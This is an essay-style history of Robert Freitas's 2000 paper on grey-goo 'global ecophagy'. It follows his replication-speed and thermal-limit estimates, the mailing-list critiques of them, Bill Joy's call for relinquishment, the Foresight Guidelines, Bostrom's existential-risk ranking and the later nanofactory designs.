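# Robert Freitas's influence on the debates about grey goo and existential risk

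## The grey-goo idea and Freitas's calculation, 1986–2000

Grey goo is a hypothetical disaster in which self-copying microscopic machines escape human control and convert Earth's living matter into more machines. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced the idea in 1986, in a book about a form of manufacturing that did not yet exist. The debate remained mostly general until Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast such machines could spread, what would limit them and how much warning people would get.

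According to a profile by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, Robert A. Freitas Jr. trained in physics, psychology and law, co-edited a 1980 NASA study of self-replicating factories in space, and wrote *Nanomedicine*, a technical study of molecular-scale medical robots. He was a research scientist at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company in Texas, when Bill Joy's essay on dangerous technologies in the April 2000 issue of *Wired* prompted him to write the paper.

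### Drexler's replicators

All manufacturing so far, from flint axes to silicon chips, has handled atoms in large groups. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler called this bulk technology and contrasted it with a molecular technology that would handle atoms and molecules individually. In the proposed process of molecular manufacturing, machines would build products by placing molecules in exact positions. As evidence that such machines can exist, Drexler pointed to the ribosomes in every cell, which build proteins by following instructions on a strand of RNA.

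Drexler's own design was the assembler, a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long, fed by conveyors and controlled by a molecular tape. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces the passage in which he turns it into a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself. Drexler counted fewer than 150 million atoms in the system, raised the figure to a billion to be safe, and assumed the machine could place a million atoms a second. Its replication time, the time it needs to make one copy, is then 1,000 seconds, which is close to a bacterium's in good conditions. In a bottle of chemicals, the first replicator would make 36 copies in ten hours, and because every copy also makes copies, the population would double 36 times in that period. There would then be more than 68 billion machines, and in less than a day they would weigh a ton.

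The bottle supplies this replicator with everything it needs. Drexler feared a free-range replicator, which would find its materials and energy in the open environment. He imagined tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that would spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He thought a simple laboratory accident might be enough to cause this, and wrote, "We cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers." The physicist Freeman Dyson had already said in a 1972 lecture, which Freitas and Merkle quote, that self-reproducing machines, unwisely used, offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster".

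Drexler remarked that the machines need be neither grey nor gooey. Freitas preferred the term "global ecophagy", the eating of the Earth's ecosystems.

### Growth without heat

According to Freitas, the machines would eat living things rather than rock because biomass serves as both building material and fuel. Carbon, the main ingredient of the diamond-like machines that Drexler had designed, makes up about 23% of living matter by weight but only about 0.03% of crustal rock, which also holds almost no usable energy. A square metre of vegetated land carries roughly 100 megajoules (MJ) of chemical energy, ten times what it receives from the sun on a cloudless day.

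Freitas assumed the smallest machine he thought plausible, with two of Drexler's manipulator arms and a simple computer. It would contain about 70 million atoms and have a mass of 1.7×10⁻¹⁸ kg. If each arm made a million placements a second, the machine would need about 100 seconds to copy itself. He also considered a replication time of one second but judged it probably out of reach, because arms moving that fast would run hot, and heat causes errors in molecular machinery.

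He then let the population grow without obstacles:

M(t) = M₀ · e^(t/τ)

Here M₀ is the mass of the first machine, τ the replication time and M(t) the mass after time t. The world's biomass is about 5×10¹⁵ kg and contains enough carbon for about 1.2×10¹⁵ kg of machines. To reach that mass from 1.7×10⁻¹⁸ kg, the machines' total mass must grow by a factor of 7×10³², whose natural logarithm is 76. The conversion therefore takes 76 replication times. At 100 seconds each, that is 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

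In each of the 76 steps, the mass grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, rather than doubling. The formula assumes that every component starts work as soon as it is ready. If each machine must be finished before it starts copying, which Freitas thought more practical, the population only doubles in each interval and needs about 109 intervals, or three hours, to reach the same mass.

Both figures ignore the obstacles the machines would face, so neither is a forecast. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need about a month to cover the globe from a single starting point. A million evenly spaced starting points would cut that to 40 minutes, but an accident would have only one, so conversion times of a few hours would require a planned attack. Scarce elements would also slow replication. Drexler's designs use so much sulphur that waiting for it could lengthen the replication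 time by as much as 41-fold, although Freitas expected careful design to overcome the milder shortages of phosphorus, nitrogen and fluorine. New plants could replace what very slow machines consumed unless the machines removed somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year.

Freitas thought the highest near-term risk came from a simple machine that feeds on one uniform, energy-rich material, rather than from an omnivorous one. His example was a machine that feeds on tyre rubber and road asphalt and is spread along highways by cars. The world's asphalt weighs less than 1% of its biomass.

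### The thermal limit

Freitas gave the most weight to the constraint of waste heat. Machines that take molecules apart and rebuild them release energy, and if too many work at once, they heat their surroundings enough to cook the material they consume. The thermal limit is the maximum speed of ecophagy that this heat allows.

Freitas calculated it for the last doubling, when half the biosphere has already become machines and the other half is about to. The Earth absorbs about 1.75×10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. To hold a steady temperature it must radiate that much back into space, plus whatever heat the replicators add, and by the Stefan–Boltzmann law the radiation rises with the fourth power of the temperature. The shortest possible last doubling is therefore the heat it releases divided by the extra heat the planet can shed:

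t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

E is the heat released by the last doubling, R the Earth's radius, ε the emissivity of its surface (Freitas used 0.97, the value for soot), σ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, T the highest surface temperature allowed, and P the incoming sunlight.

Without replicators, this simplified Earth has a temperature of 281 kelvin, or 8 °C. Suppose the attackers want to warm it by no more than 4 °C, which Freitas took to be near the threshold at which climatologists would notice at once. At 285 kelvin the planet radiates about 1.85×10¹⁷ watts, which is 10¹⁶ watts more than at 281 kelvin, so the replicators may release that much. Freitas adopted Drexler's estimate that rebuilding matter takes 100 MJ per kilogram. Rebuilding 5×10¹⁵ kg of biomass would therefore take 5×10²³ joules. At 10¹⁶ watts, this would last 5×10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months, which Freitas gives as "~20 months".

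The multiplication gives a high estimate of the heat. Drexler's estimate is per kilogram of finished product, and by Freitas's own carbon count the finished machines can weigh at most 23% as much as the biomass. Only half of them are built in the last doubling. Counting only the heat from building that half would cut the total, and with it the time, nearly ninefold, though breaking down the leftover matter would also release some heat.

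In another respect, the 20-month figure is too short. Freitas's abstract gives it as the time for ecophagy "to run to completion", but the formula covers only the last doubling. Once the population reaches the thermal limit, its total heat output cannot grow, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If the last doubling takes 20 months, the one before it takes 10, the one before that takes 5, and so on. The whole heat-limited phase would then last about 40 months.

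Freitas also calculated a faster case, with a ceiling of 300 kelvin and a replication time of 100 seconds. The machines reach the thermal limit at a total mass of 5×10¹⁰ kg, or 0.001% of the biomass. According to the growth formula, they could reach that mass in under two hours. The remaining 17 doublings take about seven months, which gives defenders time to respond.

Everything depends on two inputs, the energy cost per kilogram and the temperature that the attackers accept. Freitas tabulated the minimum last doubling for a range of both; converted from seconds, some of his values are these:

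| Highest surface temperature | 0.1 MJ/kg | 1 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 100 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12 °C) | 14 hours | 6 days | 2 months | 19 months |
| 300 K (27 °C) | 3 hours | 1 day | 12 days | 4 months |
| 320 K (47 °C) | 1 hour | 11 hours | 5 days | 7 weeks |
| 373 K (100 °C) | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 1 day | 12 days |

The top right-hand cell of the table, 20 months, is the slowest case and the one given in the abstract. Machines that did not need to avoid detection could run at temperatures up to the boiling point of water, where the last doubling takes 12 days even at 100 MJ/kg. The programmer Hal Finney took up this point within weeks on a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers into the debate but called the 20-month case absurd, because it supposes an attacker that eats the whole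 biosphere while hoping that people watch only the temperature. Robert Bradbury, who had reviewed the paper before its release, agreed in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) and answered that the paper's purpose was to define limits. That seems the right way to read the calculation, which establishes a trade-off between speed and visibility and includes 20 months as one case.

The dispute over energy requirements was harder to settle. Drexler's figure of 100 MJ/kg is for systems designed without special effort to save energy, but a stealthy attacker would make that effort. Finney pointed out that green plants already need only 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon by Freitas's own figures, and that at 10 MJ/kg the seven-month case shrinks to about three weeks. Drexler thought 0.1 MJ/kg possible in theory. Freitas had already argued that no known design came near this, and that early machines would waste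 energy, especially those complex enough to digest every kind of living tissue. Bradbury added that nearly reversible operations save energy by going slowly, and he knew of no evidence that a machine could be both efficient and fast. If he is right, the machines in the left-hand columns of the table could not work fast enough to match the times printed there. But he offered no proof, and the margin of safety shrinks in direct proportion to the energy requirement.

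Burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, enough to warm the oceans and land by only a hundredth of a degree if the heat spread evenly through them. Freitas argued that it would not spread, because the machines would sit on the vegetation under a thin layer of still air, which insulates well. If the heat stayed in the biomass and the machines, it would raise their temperature by about 5,000 degrees. He called these estimates crude and left the mixing of the atmosphere to later study. Peter McCluskey (2000), in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, questioned the assumption that all the heat would hold the machines back.

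### Four indirect routes

The thermal limit applies to machines that consume the biosphere directly. Freitas also examined four ways around it. In three of them, the machines first multiply by consuming something else.

Grey plankton would grow on the seabed and then move onto land in large numbers. They would use carbon from frozen methane and dissolved carbon dioxide, which together hold more than ten times as much carbon as all living things. Freitas calculated that they could be detected early because they would measurably warm the bottom water once their total mass reached about 20,000 tonnes, when they had used a billionth of their carbon supply. Grey lichens would build themselves from the silicon, aluminium and iron in surface rock. Because rock yields so little energy, they would have to rely on sunlight, and even with perfect dispersal they would need about 2.6 years to match the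 mass of the biosphere.

Grey dust, the scenario that later writers took up, is far quicker. The machines, which Freitas also called aerovores, would float in the air, take carbon from carbon dioxide and hydrogen from water vapour, and run on sunlight. A machine 275 nanometres in radius would copy itself in about 46 minutes. Starting from one machine, and ignoring the time it takes to spread, the population would dim the sun by 1% after 1.85 days. Freitas took that as the point of first detection, because existing instruments could measure a change of that size. Full opacity, when the machines' combined cross-section equals the surface area of the Earth, would follow at 2.0 days, about 3.5 hours after detection. The paper's abstract gives the 20-month figure but not this interval.

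Freitas replied that at full opacity the machines shade one another, so their growth stops being exponential and continues at a constant rate. Using up the rest of the atmosphere's carbon would take another 72 days, and "the defensive nanorobots can quickly catch up". In his design for the defence, aircraft or rockets would lift an 88-kilogram load of non-replicating robots from each of a million sites, about one per town. The robots would spread a mesh of carbon fibres and sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. The arithmetic is coherent, but the plan works only if the million loads are ready beforehand, and the sweep begins after the sky has darkened. Better dust monitors would help more, because detecting the machines at a hundred-millionth of their final mass, which Freitas thought possible with improved instruments, would increase the warning from 3.5 hours to about 14.

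Two replies disputed the grey-dust figures, one implying that they overstated the threat and the other that they understated it. Finney (2000), in a further *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, doubted that anyone could build a replicator from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen alone, as an airborne one would have to be. Of the three component designs that Freitas checked, one was 91% these elements by weight and the other two were less than 40%. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), in his own *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, disputed the assumption that a single chemical bond broken by ultraviolet light would disable a machine. Under that assumption, the machine needs a thick shield, which makes it large and slow. Yudkowsky observed that the assumption is cautious when an engineer wants to show that a device could work, but incautious when the aim is to set an upper limit on a weapon's speed. A sturdier machine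 could be smaller and would copy itself faster, so 3.5 hours is not the minimum.

In the fourth scenario, malicious ecophagy, the machines aim to destroy life without needing to convert it. They multiply in secret, then stop copying and attack together. Freitas calculated that killing a person in one second would take about 40 grams of machines inside the body. One milligram would take about 60 years, because halving the mass quadruples the killing time. Defence therefore depends on detecting the machines while they are still multiplying. He argued that defenders have the advantage during that phase because they can stockpile in advance, do not have to copy themselves while fighting, and need only break complex machines, which is easier than building them. Of these advantages, only the stockpile keeps its full value once the attack begins.

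To protect the biosphere, Freitas proposed about 10²¹ monitoring robots that would enter and inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth roughly once a year. Finney thought the contest was lopsided, because the defenders would have some of the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable while the attackers "can't manage to operate even as efficiently as green plants". Bradbury answered that defences would grow along with the threat and could begin with ordinary infrared sensors, and that the fair comparison was between equally sophisticated attackers and defenders. Even equally sophisticated defenders might not be ready, however. Freitas recognised this in his abstract, where he listed the physical limits on ecophagy and added that it is restricted "most importantly by our determination and readiness to stop" the replicators.

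### Accident and policy

Drexler had warned of a laboratory accident, but Freitas wrote that machines able to eat the biosphere would demand "exquisite attention to numerous complex specifications" and were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident". He expected them to come from long, purposeful work or from deliberate experiments in artificial life, perhaps with programs that evolve designs by trial and selection. The claim is plausible, given how many abilities such a machine must combine, but it is an engineer's judgement, and none of the paper's equations bears on it.

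Freitas's three recommendations follow from this mixture of confidence and worry. The first was an immediate international moratorium on artificial-life experiments in nonbiological hardware, meaning autonomous foraging replicators. He exempted biological work, which already had its own guidelines, and software simulations, which he considered essential preparation. Molecular manufacturing could continue by safer means, such as the broadcast architecture, in which machines receive their instructions from outside and cannot copy themselves without them. The second was continuous infrared satellite surveillance of the Earth's surface to find unexplained hot spots. The third was a long-term research programme on defences, including simulated attacks and methods of telling friendly machines from hostile ones, with direct sampling of land, sea and air as the technology advanced.

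The moratorium resembled the voluntary guidelines for nanotechnologists that the Foresight Institute was drafting in 1999 and 2000, with Freitas among the participants. According to Freitas and Merkle, the guidelines included the principle that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Yudkowsky thought such guidelines were sufficient for the time being and feared that a public call for a moratorium might lead to a ban on all nanotechnology.

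Freitas thanks ten people for comments on earlier versions of the paper, including Yudkowsky, then a senior associate of the Foresight Institute; Ralph Merkle, Freitas's colleague at Zyvex; and the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix. In his message of 14 May 2000, however, Yudkowsky wrote that he agreed with everything Finney had said, apart from a quibble about the title. He added that even if every detail of Freitas's paper were true, it would not show that there was a safe path to nanotechnology, because he expected molecular manufacturing to produce fighter jets and nuclear weapons in quantity before anyone could build a machine that consumed the biosphere.

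## The dispute after Bill Joy's essay, 2000–2001

Bill Joy, whose essay prompted Freitas's calculation, was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had helped create the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and the Java programming language. The Washington Post covered the essay on 12 March 2000, before it appeared in the April issue of *Wired*. Garreau (2000), in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, called the warning striking because it came from a man who had invented much of the technology in question.

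### Joy's argument

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because their products could all copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, "but one bot can become many". In an interview with Casey Walker, he added that this holds whether people's intentions are good or bad. Once someone releases something that replicates, the harm can far exceed the original act.

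Joy also worried that the new technologies would let a small group do what had once taken a state. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large programmes, but he expected the new technologies to require only knowledge. Companies were developing them for profit, which made restraint even harder.

Joy relied on Drexler for his discussion of grey goo. He had read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s, but physicists later convinced him that nanotechnology would not work soon, if at all. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics built from single molecules was now practical. Joy reread Drexler, judged the dangers greater than Drexler had, and thought an assembler likely within 20 years. He quoted Drexler's passage on omnivorous "bacteria" but gave no estimate of his own for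 how fast such machines could spread. Joy himself added the remark that grey goo could stem from "a simple laboratory accident", although Freitas prints it as part of the quotation from Drexler.

Drexler had proposed an active shield, a standing defence of machines that would find and disable dangerous replicators. Joy compared it to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles. He thought the replicators were too powerful to stop in the time available. He also thought the shield would be "extremely dangerous" because it might attack the biosphere it was meant to protect, as an immune system can attack the body. He saw relinquishment as the remaining option, by which he meant that people should hold back the most dangerous technologies by agreeing not to seek some of the knowledge behind them.

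Joy cited as precedent the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons, which was followed by the international conventions of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder this time, since the same laboratories would do both legitimate and forbidden work. Inspectors would need access to companies' secrets and to computer networks, and scientists would need an oath like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to report their colleagues.

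Freitas's paper came after Joy's essay. It is dated April 2000, but it cites personal communications of 6 and 8 May, and the first item in its reference list is Joy's essay, together with a reply that Ralph Merkle gave at a Stanford symposium on 1 April. According to Bradbury, Freitas had urged the Foresight Institute to hold back its comments on Joy until there were numbers to discuss. Joy's original warning therefore did not draw on Freitas's figures.

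### A broad ban and a narrow one

Joy and Freitas both wanted to stop certain technologies before anyone had built them. Joy's essay named whole fields without listing what should be given up in them, while Freitas's proposed moratorium covered only nonbiological replicators that forage for themselves. Joy also saw knowledge as the source of the danger, whereas Freitas wanted a long research programme to produce more of it, because he was counting on defences that nobody yet knew how to build.

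Most replies to Joy concerned the breadth of his proposal. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, accepted in Communications of the ACM that relinquishment "at the right level" was part of a responsible answer. But he thought giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology was untenable, because competition makes standing still economic suicide. In a rebuttal first published that October, Kurzweil (2000) called instead for ethical guidelines and oversight. Max More, a philosopher who led the Extropy Institute, rejected relinquishment as unworkable and unethical. In an exchange reposted in *Fukuyama on Bill Joy's relinquishment* (Molloy, 2001), the political theorist Francis Fukuyama doubted that anyone could get scientists to renounce science.

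Joy did not back down at once. In May 2000 he told an audience at the National Science Foundation, "I won't work on nanotechnology", according to Route Fifty's *Sun's Bill Joy doubts good things will come in small packages* (2000). By August his demands had become more specific. In *Gare aux robots cinglés*, published in the French newspaper *Libération*, Joy (2000) asked for compulsory insurance for companies that use dangerous techniques, and for secure, internationally supervised laboratories for work on organisms such as smallpox. He wanted an outright ban only on technologies such as "unlimited" nanotechnology, and added that some leading nanotechnologists agreed with him. He named none of them, but Freitas's moratorium fits the description and was close to what Joy wanted on this point.

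### The Foresight Guidelines

Nanotechnologists had begun to draw that narrower line before Joy's essay appeared. Members of the Foresight Institute had discussed regulation throughout the 1990s, and a workshop led to the *Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology*, drafted in 1999 and 2000. Freitas and Merkle, who both took part, compare the guidelines to the recombinant DNA rules that biologists had adopted almost three decades earlier.

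Two of the safeguards make a replicator depend on something the open environment does not supply. In the broadcast architecture, which Freitas also recommended, a machine stops replicating when its operator stops transmitting. In the other safeguard, the machine needs either an artificial "vitamin", a substance not found in nature, or a single artificial fuel. A machine that escapes may have all the carbon and energy it needs, but it cannot make more copies once it runs out of the vitamin.

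Other provisions address the possibility that a machine might change. If a replicator does carry its own blueprint, the blueprint should be encrypted, so that any copying error scrambles all of it instead of producing a slightly altered machine that could evolve further. The drafters also suggested termination dates and audit trails. Freeman Dyson found the encryption idea the most interesting part and thought the whole document "a bit too cautious".

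These measures are a good answer to accidents, since a vitamin-dependent machine would need several independent failures before it could survive in the wild, but they do little against an attacker, who would leave them out. To deal with attackers, the drafters relied on legal liability, criminal prosecution and restricted access to the technology, and they specified that restrictions should not hinder defensive work. In *Global Technology Regulation*, Hughes (2007) described the dependence on special resources to readers in ethics and still expected the threat of deliberate or accidental release to become real.

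In June 2000, Zyvex, where Freitas and Merkle worked, became the first company to endorse the principles of the Guidelines. Freitas and Merkle say the Guidelines also helped to shape an amendment to a nanotechnology bill that the House of Representatives passed in May 2003. The amendment called for a study of safety standards, including standards for self-replicating machines and their release into nature. The final law called only for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible.

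### Finney's critique

Hal Finney posted his critique on 13 May 2000, five days after the latest communication that Freitas cites. Finney objected to the paper's conclusion that defenders could readily deal with grey goo.

The 20-month figure is for machines designed to avoid detection. Freitas had stated this, and Finney raised it as an objection. In his conclusion, however, Freitas treats the 20 months as "plenty of advance warning", which is harder to defend. Once people have noticed the machines, an attacker has no reason to keep them cool, and at the boiling point of water the last doubling takes only 12 days. The 20-month figure is therefore a poor guide to how long defenders would have after an alarm.

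Finney was also right that at 10 MJ/kg the seven-month scenario would take only about three weeks. Freitas's table gives a million seconds for the last doubling, so the whole heat-limited phase lasts 23 days. Finney described 10 MJ/kg as modestly better than living things manage. He may have understated his case, because Freitas's figure of 38 MJ for plants is per kilogram of carbon, which comes to about 9 MJ per kilogram of living matter. But plants grow slowly, and Bradbury doubted that a machine could be both energy-efficient and fast, an objection that applies to this scenario too.

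Finney wrote that with Drexler's most efficient design, "things would be over in minutes", and perhaps in as little as 76 seconds from a single machine to the whole biosphere. Freitas's paper does include the 76-second figure, but it comes from a growth formula that ignores heat and assumes a replication time of one second, which Freitas called "probably unachievable", not from an efficient design. At the 100 seconds he thought plausible, the same formula gives more than two hours. Even at 0.1 MJ/kg, by the paper's thermal table, the last doubling would take at least about 17 minutes unless the surface got hotter than boiling water. Finney called the figure one of the paper's "more extravagant" extrapolations, and his argument does not depend on it.

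Finney's main objection was to the strategic scenario, in which Freitas set robots that patrol the world's living cells against attackers less efficient than plants. Finney wrote that grey goo could have destroyed the world "ten times over" before anyone had such a defence working. Freitas had stated that he assumed "technological equivalence" between the two sides, but he did not apply this assumption throughout. He justified the 100 MJ/kg in the thermal calculation by the wastefulness of early machines, whereas the cell-by-cell patrol would require mature technology. Bradbury conceded that the assumption of parity was "perhaps not well discussed" and that the paper would need significant changes to treat early and mature threats separately.

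Bradbury and Finney disagreed partly because they had different defences in mind. Bradbury replied that existing sensors could find very small hot spots, and Finney answered that he had meant the patrol inside cells. Both can be right, but hot spots must also be removed once they are found. Bradbury proposed doing this with stockpiles of radiation weapons such as neutron beams, since disrupting a tiny machine takes far less energy than building one. He thought prepared defenders could deploy within days to weeks, so it hardly mattered whether they had seven months or 20, though the time available would matter a great deal if it were only Finney's three weeks.

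Finney also noticed that Freitas had reversed the usual argument that grey goo has the advantage because it only has to destroy, while defenders have to preserve. In Freitas's account, the replicators have to survive and copy themselves, and the defenders have to destroy them. Bradbury agreed, because a single machine that cannot multiply threatens nobody. Yudkowsky, however, doubted that military replicators would wait passively for the nets. He compared the analysis to trying to prove the internet secure by showing that a computer's transistors are reliable, and pointed out that people could not protect their own computers even though they controlled every byte in them.

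Finney also suspected a political motive. He wrote that Foresight seemed to have decided some years earlier to play down grey goo, and that the paper fitted that position. Bradbury doubted that Foresight had made such a decision. The paper's recommendations support his view, since an author who wanted to calm the public would be unlikely to call for an immediate international moratorium and permanent satellite surveillance. But the abstract is reassuring. Finney advised leaving out the strategy and keeping the numbers. Bradbury replied that other reviewers had pressed Freitas to add more strategy.

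### The danger of the shield

Freitas and Merkle report that Joy, responding to Freitas, called a shield against ecophagy "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". They date the remark to late 2000, but Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, cites as its source an article by Joy in the Summer 2000 issue of *New Perspectives Quarterly*.

Freitas's design answers part of the objection. His defensive robots would ideally not replicate, so they could not become a second grey goo, but they could still make mistakes. The patrol would inspect about 10¹⁹ cells a second and trigger an immediate response wherever it found an intruder. If it raised a false alarm once in a thousand trillion inspections, it would attack healthy tissue 10,000 times a second. Freitas listed telling friend from foe as a subject for future research, conceding that he had no solution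 in 2000.

Freitas and Merkle answered that attempts to block research would fail and would mainly slow the responsible groups that might build defences, making the world more dangerous. They quoted the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who recalled that Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rocketry in 1875 and that German missiles later fell on London. Reynolds, a Foresight board member, had already replied to Joy with a similar argument. In a passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"*, he warned that limits on research could lengthen the "window of vulnerability" between the first dangerous machines and mature defences.

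The argument depends on its first premise, that some groups will go ahead whatever the law says. If that is true, it is reckless to forbid everyone else to prepare. Freitas and Merkle allowed that a completely effective ban might work in theory, but they dismissed it as infeasible without examining Joy's example of biological weapons. The argument also shows at most that having no shield could be worse than having one, which doesn't make the shield any safer.

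Freitas and his co-author supported some bans. In the 2006 essay, which reworks parts of their book, Freitas again proposed outlawing the most dangerous systems and permitting the rest under regulation, much as governments treat highway flares differently from nuclear explosives. Because he accepted that criminals would evade the law, he also wanted monitoring and prepared defences. He was arguing partly against Howard (2002), whose *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* opened its case for an "inner space treaty" with a quotation from Joy.

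Joy's emphasis had shifted by then. Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today* quotes him from the December 2003 issue of *Wired*: "These technologies won't stop themselves", so people should do what they can "to give the good guys a head start". Freitas and Merkle read this as an admission. Joy does accept their premise that development will continue, but he does not withdraw his objection to the shield here.

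### Readers outside nanotechnology

The first readers of *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* were mostly people who already cared about the subject. In *Thinking about nanotech accidents*, the Foresight Institute asked members to read or skim the paper before their next meeting, and Finney recommended it to a second mailing list after the first had argued over it. Joy was an early reader from outside this group, if Freitas and Merkle describe his remark correctly. The institute's online copy records a French translation by Patrick Macé in February 2001.

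The clearest evidence that Freitas's paper reached a wider public comes from Germany. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, which had reprinted Joy's essay in June, published an article in August by Frank Schirrmacher, one of its publishers, who had visited Freitas at Zyvex. *Beyond 2001* (Schirrmacher 2000) introduced the paper as a welcome answer to Joy, and the website Edge carried an English version the same month. Schirrmacher understood that the paper was about detecting and stopping replicators and that global warming could reveal them, but he misreported one of its calculations. He wrote that Freitas had worked out the energy consumption of all the world's insects and birds, when Freitas had estimated how much air their breathing passages hold, because airborne replicators might hide there.

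Schirrmacher also wrote that the paper had already gone to the American officials in charge of President Clinton's nanotechnology initiative, and he called it "an advisory paper intended for politicians". He did not name the officials or report what they thought of it.

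## From accident to deliberate misuse, 2001–2008

In April 2001 the philosopher Nick Bostrom presented a paper on human extinction to a gathering of the Foresight Institute's senior associates in Palo Alto. Freitas commented on the paper, and Bostrom discussed it with Joy. The published version, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of sudden extinction and put accidental grey goo five places lower.

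### Bostrom's ranking

Bostrom classified risks by how many people they affect and how badly. An existential risk affects all of humanity, and he defined it as one whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war or a dark age does not qualify if civilisation can eventually rebuild.

Bostrom holds that a risk exists as long as the best available knowledge cannot rule it out. His example is the first atomic bomb test, when some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but the risk was real for people who did not yet know that. By this standard, grey goo can be an existential risk even if free-range replicators later prove impossible. Bostrom added that nobody can manage existential risks by trial and error, because there may be no chance to learn from the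 first error.

Nick Bostrom called sudden extinctions "bangs" and ranked them roughly from most to least probable. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living, badly programmed superintelligence and an engineered pathogen. Accidental grey goo came sixth. He offered the ranking as a basis for discussion and gave no separate probabilities, but he thought it misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25%.

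Bostrom cites Freitas's ecophagy paper three times, always alongside other sources. He cites it with two books by Drexler and a paper by Merkle and colleagues for the statement that mature nanotechnology will allow bacterium-sized robots that replicate and feed on "dirt or other organic matter". He also cites it for the judgement that accidents are a smaller concern than malice, along with *Engines of Creation* and a Foresight Institute background paper from 1987–1991. These two older works suggest that the judgement did not begin with Freitas. The third citation is in an endnote on managing the risks of nanotechnology, which lists eight works.

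Bostrom's paper uses none of Freitas's numbers. It mentions that replicators might block out sunlight, as Freitas's grey dust would, but does not say how quickly. The numbers would have mattered to Bostrom's argument, because he thought a destructive nanobot "considerably easier to develop" than an effective defence and therefore expected a period of vulnerability. Freitas had concluded that every scenario he examined seemed to leave time for detection and defence.

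The two views are partly compatible. Freitas compared attackers and defenders with equally advanced technology, while Bostrom asked which side would have its technology first. But Bostrom also wrote that with replicators of this kind "even a single breach could be terminal". That is true only if defenders cannot use the warning time that Freitas calculated, and Bostrom did not discuss that calculation.

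Freitas and Bostrom also differed on policy. Freitas had called for an immediate moratorium on foraging replicators. Bostrom doubted that any ban could be completely effective and recommended "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that defences arrive first. Freitas's proposed research programme on defences fits this approach well, but Bostrom went further. He argued that states might have to use force against a country that refused to regulate assemblers, and he wanted superintelligence to come early, partly because it could shorten the period before defences against replicators were ready.

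Bostrom also considered accidents. He listed engineering safeguards like those in the Foresight Guidelines, which he cited, but doubted that armed states would keep to them. Nuclear technology can in principle be entirely peaceful, yet it produced arsenals on hair-trigger alert, which risk accidental war. Citing the researcher Mark Gubrud, he added that molecular manufacturing might give rival states stronger reasons than nuclear weapons had to build up arms and strike first.

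### Factories instead of replicators

Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler also came to worry most about military competition. Phoenix was director of research at the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group concerned with the effects of molecular manufacturing. Their paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* appeared in the journal *Nanotechnology* in June 2004.

Production can grow exponentially when factories make more factories. Drexler's early designs relied on microscopic machines that each carried everything needed to copy themselves. He and Phoenix argued that exponential growth does not require such machines. They called a system autoproductive if people can use it to make a duplicate, but only with substantial outside help. Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) compares such systems to ordinary tools, which people have always used to make more and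 better tools. A blacksmith's hammer can help make another hammer, but nobody fears that hammers will multiply out of control.

The autoproductive system they had in mind was the nanofactory, a desktop machine in which fixed nanoscale devices build small parts and larger devices join them into bigger ones. Merkle had developed this arrangement, called convergent assembly, and Freitas and Merkle describe a similar nanofactory that Phoenix designed in 2003. A nanofactory can make the parts of a second one if its owner supplies the material and instructions. The second needs the same supplies, so the number of nanofactories stops growing when people stop supplying them.

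A nanofactory could not run wild because it lacks abilities that a free-range replicator must have:

- It cannot move. According to the Institute of Physics press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the factory would be no more mobile than a desktop printer, and an arm removed from it would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket.
- It does not need to contain a description of itself. A free-range replicator must carry its complete blueprint and a computer to interpret it, whereas a nanofactory receives its instructions from outside.
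- It cannot digest natural material. It needs purified feedstock, while a replicator in the wild would have to break down whatever chemicals it found into usable parts.

Phoenix's centre, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, added that a replicator would need a shell to keep out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light. All these abilities would have to fit into one tiny package, and a manufacturer would gain nothing by adding them to a factory. Phoenix therefore concluded that runaway replication could result only from "a deliberate and difficult engineering process, not an accident". Freitas had made much the same judgement in 2000, but he based it on the difficulty of building a machine that could eat the biosphere. Phoenix and Drexler added a reason why nobody developing the technology would need to build one.

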